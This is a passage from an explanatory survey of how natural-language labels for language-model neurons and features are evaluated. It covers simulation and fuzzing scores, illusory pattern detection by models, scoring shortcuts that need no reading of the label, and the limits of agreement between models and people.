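| The model that wrote the label | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| The wording of the label | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Rewording a label hardly changed the scores, but using a different ten examples changed them almost completely. Low agreement between draws can also arise when all features are about equally good, because there are few stable differences to find. Even then, a feature's score from a single draw is weak evidence about that feature.

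The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora, but the ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile and the ten best on C4, a collection of web pages, overlapped less than chance would predict. A feature may mean something different in Wikipedia than in computer code, but that is a less convincing explanation for two collections of general text. Anyone who uses such scores to choose the "clearest" features for closer study is probably choosing partly at random.

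The choice of corpus also determines which labels can be tested. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active somewhere in the Pile sample, at least 43 were never active in the Wikipedia sample.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting the corpus, the method of sampling, the number of draws and a measure of stability. A study with human annotators could do this by giving each person a different ten of a unit's top 100 texts, and then testing all the labels on the same held-out texts. Yan and colleagues automate a similar idea. They resample the data 100 times, label the neuron again each time, and keep the most frequent labels until these account for 95 of the 100 runs. A neuron that ends up with one label is more stable than one that needs six. But resampling a single corpus is no substitute for using a second one.

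### Activation and use

A label can predict a unit's activation perfectly and still leave out what the model uses the unit for. If a unit activated on every opening quotation mark, the label "opening quotation marks" would pass any test in this section, but the unit's role might be to make a closing mark more likely later.

To test for this, researchers have to change the unit and observe how the model's output changes. He and colleagues amplified a feature while the model wrote text, did the same for two random features, and then had a language model pick the set of texts that matched the label. They also tested whether texts written to fit the label activated the feature more than unrelated texts did. In the later layers of Gemma-2-9B, more than 80% of labels passed this activation test, but the share that passed the output test kept falling, reaching its lowest point in the last layer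 they examined.

Choosing labels by how strongly their texts activate a feature may make them worse at describing how the model uses it. When He and colleagues let their system choose this way from ten candidate labels instead of two, the final labels became better at producing text that activated the feature but scored lower on the output test.

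## Using language models in place of human annotators

Many researchers now have language models both write and test labels, because a model can label thousands of units in the time a person needs for a handful. But models make some of the same mistakes as people, and automated scoring adds another problem because a scorer could sometimes do well without reading the label.

### One model writes the label, another predicts from it

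The procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation of each token, and writes a label.
2. A *simulator*, which is also a language model, sees only the label and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
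3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the label's score.

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. Most labels scored low. Bau Lab's course notes on the method, *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer.

A low score can result from a poor label, a poor simulator or a neuron that responds to nothing describable. To help separate these causes, Bills and colleagues paid contractors to write labels and evaluate them. OpenAI concluded in its announcement of the work that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, but that was in 2023, and the model is now long out of date. Bau Lab reports that simulators also fell short of human performance. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same GPT-4 labels and found high error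 rates even among the most confident ones.

The score also favours broad labels. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, but it loses few points if "stop" rarely appears in the test texts without one of those words before it. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in any correlation that uses only top-activating and random texts.

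Later researchers added simpler tests, including the detection test described earlier. In another, called *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens fit the label.

### Models also report patterns that aren't there

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) compares a model's labels with people's judgment. An *attention head* is a part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. Elhelo and Geva used each head's weights to work out which words it promotes for a given input word. For example, one head promotes "month" for the input "week" and "year" for the input "month". They gave GPT-4o 30 input words per head, each with the five words the head promotes most, and GPT-4o either described a pattern or answered "Unclear".

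Five graduate students then checked 272 heads. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its mistakes, or about 17% of all the heads, it had described a pattern that the students could not see. When the students did see a pattern, GPT-4o had described one 95% of the time.

These figures allow an estimate of GPT-4o's false-alarm rate. It was wrong about roughly 54 heads, reporting a nonexistent pattern in 47 and missing a visible one in 7. The 7 misses are 5% of the heads with a visible pattern, so about 141 heads had one and 131 did not. GPT-4o therefore reported a pattern in 47 of the 131 patternless heads, or 36% (32% to 41%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). About a quarter of all the patterns it reported were not there.

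The rate is close to the 33% for one person reading random sentences in the BERT study, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. The students' judgment is an imperfect standard. They read GPT-4o's description alongside the words, which may have led them to see patterns they would not have found themselves. But they counted a pattern only if it fit at least 20 of the 30 words, a threshold that was not in GPT-4o's instructions.

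GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, the newest of them GPT-5.2, with 100 people on each of three tasks from psychology. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about another, with the same ratio of good to bad behaviour in both. When asked to choose a teammate, people picked the less-described community 46% of the time, and the models did so 15% of the time on average.

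Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusory link between the larger group and good behaviour, but a slight preference for the group with more examples is reasonable. A cautious reader might add one good and one bad act to each group's count to allow for the small samples. The larger community then behaves well 19 times out of 28 (68%) and the smaller one 10 times out of 15 (67%), so someone who always picks the community more likely to behave well would always pick the larger. Stronger evidence comes from a variation on the task in which the smaller community behaved slightly better, even after this adjustment. The four models tested still chose the larger one 65% to 78% of the time.

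In a task closer to labelling, participants read about two events that might be connected and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34, the nine models 5.37 and GPT-5.2 6.24. When the researchers added evidence against a connection and retested four of the models, their ratings fell to about 2.6. Those models can evidently use evidence, but they lean towards a connection when they have little of it. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap, but their ratings were still 11% higher than people's.

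### Letting a model answer "no pattern"

Some of these false alarms may come from the wording of the question. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain the regularity in series of five numbers, such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. They then repeated the experiment with a sentence added to the prompt that allowed the model to answer that the series was random. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong rule for 100 random series.

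| Model | Wrong rule, original prompt | Wrong rule, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 17% |
| o3 | 48% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 14% |
| Average | 73% | 22% |

With the extra sentence, the share of "random" answers rose from 12.8% to 75.8% on average. The models explained regular series at least as well as before, so the sentence did not make them overlook real patterns. But it had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so researchers need to test it on the model they plan to use.

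The original prompt also produced both kinds of false alarm described earlier. For 24 of the 100 random series, o3 found a rule that fit the five numbers by coincidence. For another 48, it gave a rule that did not fit. Some o3 and o4-mini answers used atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country codes.

The researchers also used o3 to grade the answers, and it marked 48 of its own explanations as wrong, though they acknowledge that this grading is imperfect. So an easy precaution is to show a model its label again in a separate step and ask which texts fit it. This would catch patterns the model imagined, but not patterns that are in the texts by chance.

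Letting the models answer "random" helped much less with series that were almost regular, such as 8, 10, 10, 11, 12, where one number is off by one. The models still gave a wrong explanation for about half of these. This is a concern for labelling because the top-activating texts of a meaningless direction often resemble one another, and a model may be just as poor at recognising that such a group has no real pattern.

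Some labelling prompts now include a similar option. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) told GPT-4o-mini to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences had no common thread, and added "Do NOT force a label if the pattern is weak or ambiguous." They report that most features received coherent labels, but they don't report how often the model answered "Unlabelable", and they did not try the prompt on random sentences. In the same prompt, they told the model that its goal was to find a specific, coherent pattern and asked for the most specific thread possible, which may have weakened the warning.

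Evidence from other labelling studies is mixed on whether annotators use options such as "Unclear". They often chose such options in Sun and colleagues' study but hardly ever in Shafran and colleagues'. GPT-4o invented patterns for attention heads even though it could answer "Unclear".

Researchers can test whether a model is reliable with their own prompt by running the prompt on control groups. This is much easier with models than with people, because an extra 300 groups cost little and a model doesn't get tired. The controls should include both random texts and top-activating texts for random directions, because models seem to struggle most with texts that almost share a pattern.

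### Scoring a label without reading it

A false label should do badly when a second model uses it to make predictions. That safeguard works only if the predictions depend on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of the model GPT-2 small, and found that the marks alone almost gave away the answers:

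1. Each activating text is an extract of 17 tokens, cut so that the token with the highest activation is in the middle. In 91.3% of these extracts, the ninth token has the highest activation.
2. The program marks the strongly active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth.
3. A text that doesn't activate the feature has no active tokens, so the program marks random positions instead. It restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so it keeps choosing the same positions, and these almost never include the ninth.
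4. The program also puts more marks in the texts that don't activate the feature, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

A simple rule, "answer yes if the ninth token has a mark", therefore does better than the language models that had read the labels. Chen measured this by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of activating texts accepted and the share of other texts rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. The rule scored 0.979, and the language models scored 0.838 on the same tests. A second rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969.

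Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the current version of the program. If the program had placed marks in the non-activating texts at new random positions each time, the first rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the models. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks are, so its result is safer.

The language models don't seem to have relied on the ninth token, which would have given them much higher scores. They also accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts where that token was unmarked, though 11 texts are too few to be sure. They tended to do better on features where the counting rule did well, so they may have used the number of marks.

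On its own, a score of 0.838 is therefore weak evidence for a label, even if the models did use the label. The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from labels and the stored extracts. The same kind of model trained without labels scored 83% as high.

Simulation scores have a different weakness. OpenAI's test sets combine a neuron's top-activating texts with random ones, and the files list the five strongest first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts, and none elsewhere, averaged 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts and could not have used it. But the result shows how much credit the score gives for knowing which texts are active, even to a predictor that has no idea which words matter. Chen separates the two parts of the correlation:

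r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variation in actual activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gave every word in a text that text's average activation would score η, which averages 0.288 for these neurons. Researchers who want to know whether a label identifies the right words should therefore report r_w as well as r.

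Chen suggests several remedies:

- **Shuffle the labels.** Give the scorer a label from a different feature and check that its score collapses. This is the automated version of the placebo labels that Ash and colleagues used.
- **Report the best rule that ignores the label.** A scorer should beat it on the same texts.
- **Cut the texts at random places**, so that the strongest token can be anywhere.
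- **Copy the marks.** Mark each non-activating text in the same positions as a randomly chosen activating one. Rules that use only the marks will then average 0.5. Chen proved this mathematically but did not build such a test.

Chen ran the shuffled-label test on randomly cut texts for 49 features. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models clearly used the labels. Jev's scores for the 49 features on these texts correlated at 0.73 with its scores on the stored extracts, so the stored extracts may inflate scores without greatly changing which features score highest.

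A label that passes these checks helps to predict activations, but the feature may not reflect anything the model learned, since features from untrained networks can also score well.

### When the scorer can guess the answer

A scorer may also do well by using general knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of text classifiers, such as a program that sorts biographies by profession. A language model read an explanation of how a classifier works, then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts. Good predictions were supposed to show that the explanation was useful.

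The classifier had misjudged half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 with no explanation and no examples of the classifier's decisions. To reach 0.7, a model must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

Adding an explanation changed few of the answers. One method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both had an average score of 0.712 on a set of medical professions.

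One fix is to replace the class names with codes such as "Class_0", so that the language model has to learn what each code means from the explanation. But Poché and colleagues found that an explanation that simply gave away the name, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon", then beat every real method, even though it revealed nothing about how the classifier makes decisions.

These results concern classifiers, not neurons or features, but a scorer of unit labels could use a similar shortcut by predicting which words tend to activate features in general. Shuffling the labels would reveal this shortcut because the score would hardly fall. In Chen's experiments, the score fell almost to zero.

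### Checking models against people

Researchers often defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with people. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini to evaluate a new way of training sparse autoencoders. The model read a feature's label and 15 new texts, and predicted which texts would activate the feature. For comparison, three people studied 30 features, wrote their own labels and made 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched the model's. The features' human and model scores had a correlation of 0.74.

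A 97.3% match can correspond to very different levels of chance-corrected agreement, depending on how often the judges say yes. The table shows these levels, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Share of answers that are yes | Agreement expected by chance | Chance-corrected agreement when 97.3% match |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.72 |
| 2% | 96% | 0.31 |

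Jin and colleagues do not report the share of yes answers. The only set of 15 texts they print for the model is for a feature that responds to round shapes, and about six of those texts contain a matching word. If that is typical, the agreement is very high and not just due to chance. A study that reports a match rate should also report the share of yes answers.

The correlation is less impressive than the match rate because it compares scores for whole features. With 15 texts per feature, one different answer can change a score by almost 7 percentage points. Scores averaged about 92% in the main evaluation, which left little room for features to differ, so about 12 mismatches per person across 30 features could easily change how the features rank. The correlation is also based on only 30 features, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87.

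High agreement can also hide shared mistakes. If GPT-5-mini was right about 92% of the texts for these 30 features, as it was in the main evaluation, then it was wrong about 8% of them. People disagreed with it on only 2.7%. Each prediction is either yes or no, so anyone who agreed with the model when it was wrong was also wrong, and people would have shared at least about two-thirds of its mistakes. This is not surprising, because people and the model both based their labels on a feature's top-activating texts.

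A language model and a human annotator can agree closely on which groups of text contain a pattern even when many of the patterns they report are false. Suppose that half of the groups in a study contain a real pattern, and that the person and the model each find 95% of these. Both also report a pattern in the same 35% of the groups without one. They will agree on about 95% of all groups, yet 27% of the patterns each reports will be false. Shared errors like these are plausible because language models learn from human writing and may pick up the same associations between words that mislead people.

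Agreement between people and a model does not show that either is right. Researchers can check both sets of predictions about new texts against the unit's actual activations. They can also give the people and the model the same control groups, which have no common pattern, and measure how often each reports one.
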